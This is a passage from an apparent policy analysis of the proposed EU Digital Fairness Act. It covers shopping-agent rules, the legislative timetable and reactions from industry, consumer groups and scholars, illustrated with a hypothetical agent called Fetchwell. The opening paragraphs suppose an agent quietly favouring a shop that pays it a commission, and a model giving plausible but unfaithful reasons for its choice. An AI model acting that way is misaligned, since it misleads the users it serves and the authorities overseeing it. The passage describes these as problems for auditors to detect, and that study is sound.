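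Even a complete log may not explain why an agent made a choice. Fetchwell could ask the model why it preferred Ohrwerk, but the answer would be weak evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on the result. An authority would get better evidence from a controlled test. It could offer the agent the same headphones at the same price from two equally good shops, randomly vary which shop pays a commission, and repeat the purchase 200 times. If the commission made no difference, the agent should choose the paying shop about 100 times. It would choose that shop 130 or more times by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The authority would need to test the version of the agent that made the original choice, so the log should identify it.

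An authority could skip this test for an ordinary commission, but the test would be useful where Fetchwell denies any tie to Ohrwerk or advertises its agent as neutral. For most disputes, a short record of each order would be enough, listing the request, the offers compared, the choice, any payment, and what the user saw and approved. Parliament and the Council could require that record and set a date for deleting it, because a permanent archive of everything Marta had considered buying would create a privacy problem.

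### The timetable

Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text before the act can become law. Each first works out its own position, and their negotiators then usually settle the differences in meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted on 12 November 2026 that neither institution had taken a position. The EU treaties set no deadline for this first stage.

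Under Article 40, the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The blog calls this short for a law that requires businesses across the EU to redesign their interfaces. Fetchwell could probably add three confirmation settings within a year, but the maker of a coffee machine without a screen might have to change hardware that is already in people's kitchens.

The expert reactions by Busch and colleagues came with a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Earlier laws suggest that this is possible but not certain. The Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Digital Fairness Act would enter into force in October 2028 and apply from October 2029. The AI Act took more than three years, and at that pace the Digital Fairness Act would not apply until 2031. If the talks were still going on after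 the European election due in 2029, the new Parliament would have to decide whether to continue them.

The Commission's own enforcement powers also depend on the new CPC regulation. If the act were ready before that regulation, national authorities would have to enforce Article 26 without it.

### Reactions to the agent rules

Few of the early reactions discuss shopping agents in detail. Busch, in the statement with colleagues, called the agent rules especially important. The most specific criticism came from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, which objects in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge* (Peters, 2026) that data protection, consumer protection and market surveillance bodies would all oversee AI chatbots and agents. It calls the result an "enforcement maze" and predicts inconsistent decisions and high compliance costs.

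Fetchwell could have to deal with all three: a consumer authority over a hidden commission, a data protection authority over the sale of Marta's purchase history, and a market surveillance authority over the agent's failure to identify itself as AI. But these are different problems, so a company that caused all of them would have little reason to object to facing three authorities. The objection is stronger where one screen breaks two laws, for example by pressuring Marta to share data she doesn't need to share. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the EU's Court of Justice allowed separate proceedings over the same facts only under strict conditions, including coordination between the authorities and a proportionate total penalty.

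Busch and colleagues also note that laws such as the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the act where they overlap. That helps little with Article 26, since Busch thinks the EU's other digital laws leave the subject of agents open.

Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to update the list of banned designs through delegated acts, though they have not yet assessed agents and technological neutrality. That power comes from Articles 10 and 17, so the Commission could not use it to add a log or a compulsory spending limit to Article 26. Adding either after adoption would require a new law. Sibony and colleagues also expect a regulation to help enforcement in cross-border cases, particularly if the CPC reform passes too.

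### Reactions to the act as a whole

Consumer groups support the proposal. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published a day before the proposal, BEUC urged Parliament and the Council to support the proposal's aims. BEUC also welcomed the CPC reform, which it expects to give a larger role to organisations that alert authorities to infringements. This role could matter for shopping agents, because a group such as DECO may hear from hundreds of users before an authority notices a pattern.

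Businesses mostly want the EU to enforce the laws it already has. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticises the added bureaucracy, and SMEunited, which represents small firms, warns of overlapping duties and legal uncertainty. Three retail associations, EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe, cite their own 2024 study, which found existing law largely adequate against dark patterns. They would accept stronger Commission powers if they were clear and proportionate, partly because they want action against non-EU sellers that ignore the rules.

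The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made much the same argument in the consultation, and says it has only "surface appeal". BEUC cites a 2022 Commission study in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. Either weak rules or weak enforcement could produce that figure, so it is consistent with both sides' cases. The appeal to existing law is less convincing in the case of shopping agents, because no current EU rule gives Marta a choice of confirmation settings.

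Industry groups also object to the rules on vulnerable consumers. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), the German online retail association bevh complains that traders would have to prove they didn't know an advertisement's target group included vulnerable people. Peters reports that CCIA fears companies would have to monitor users to find out. The articles on personalised advertising and prices would not require such monitoring, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the new wording on vulnerability comes largely from the existing rules on aggressive practices. CCIA has a better objection to the ban on repeated prompts, which it says could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication. Fetchwell should be free to send Marta such a reminder, because her account stores her card.

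Some scholars wanted a more fundamental reform. DSA Observatory (2026) proposed extending the definition of commercial practices to everything that influences consumers online, and treating the exploitation of their digital vulnerability as a breach of professional diligence. Busch's main proposed amendment is much narrower. The act would require consumers to confirm a paid subscription when a free trial ends, and Busch wants the same protection for trials that cost a token €1.
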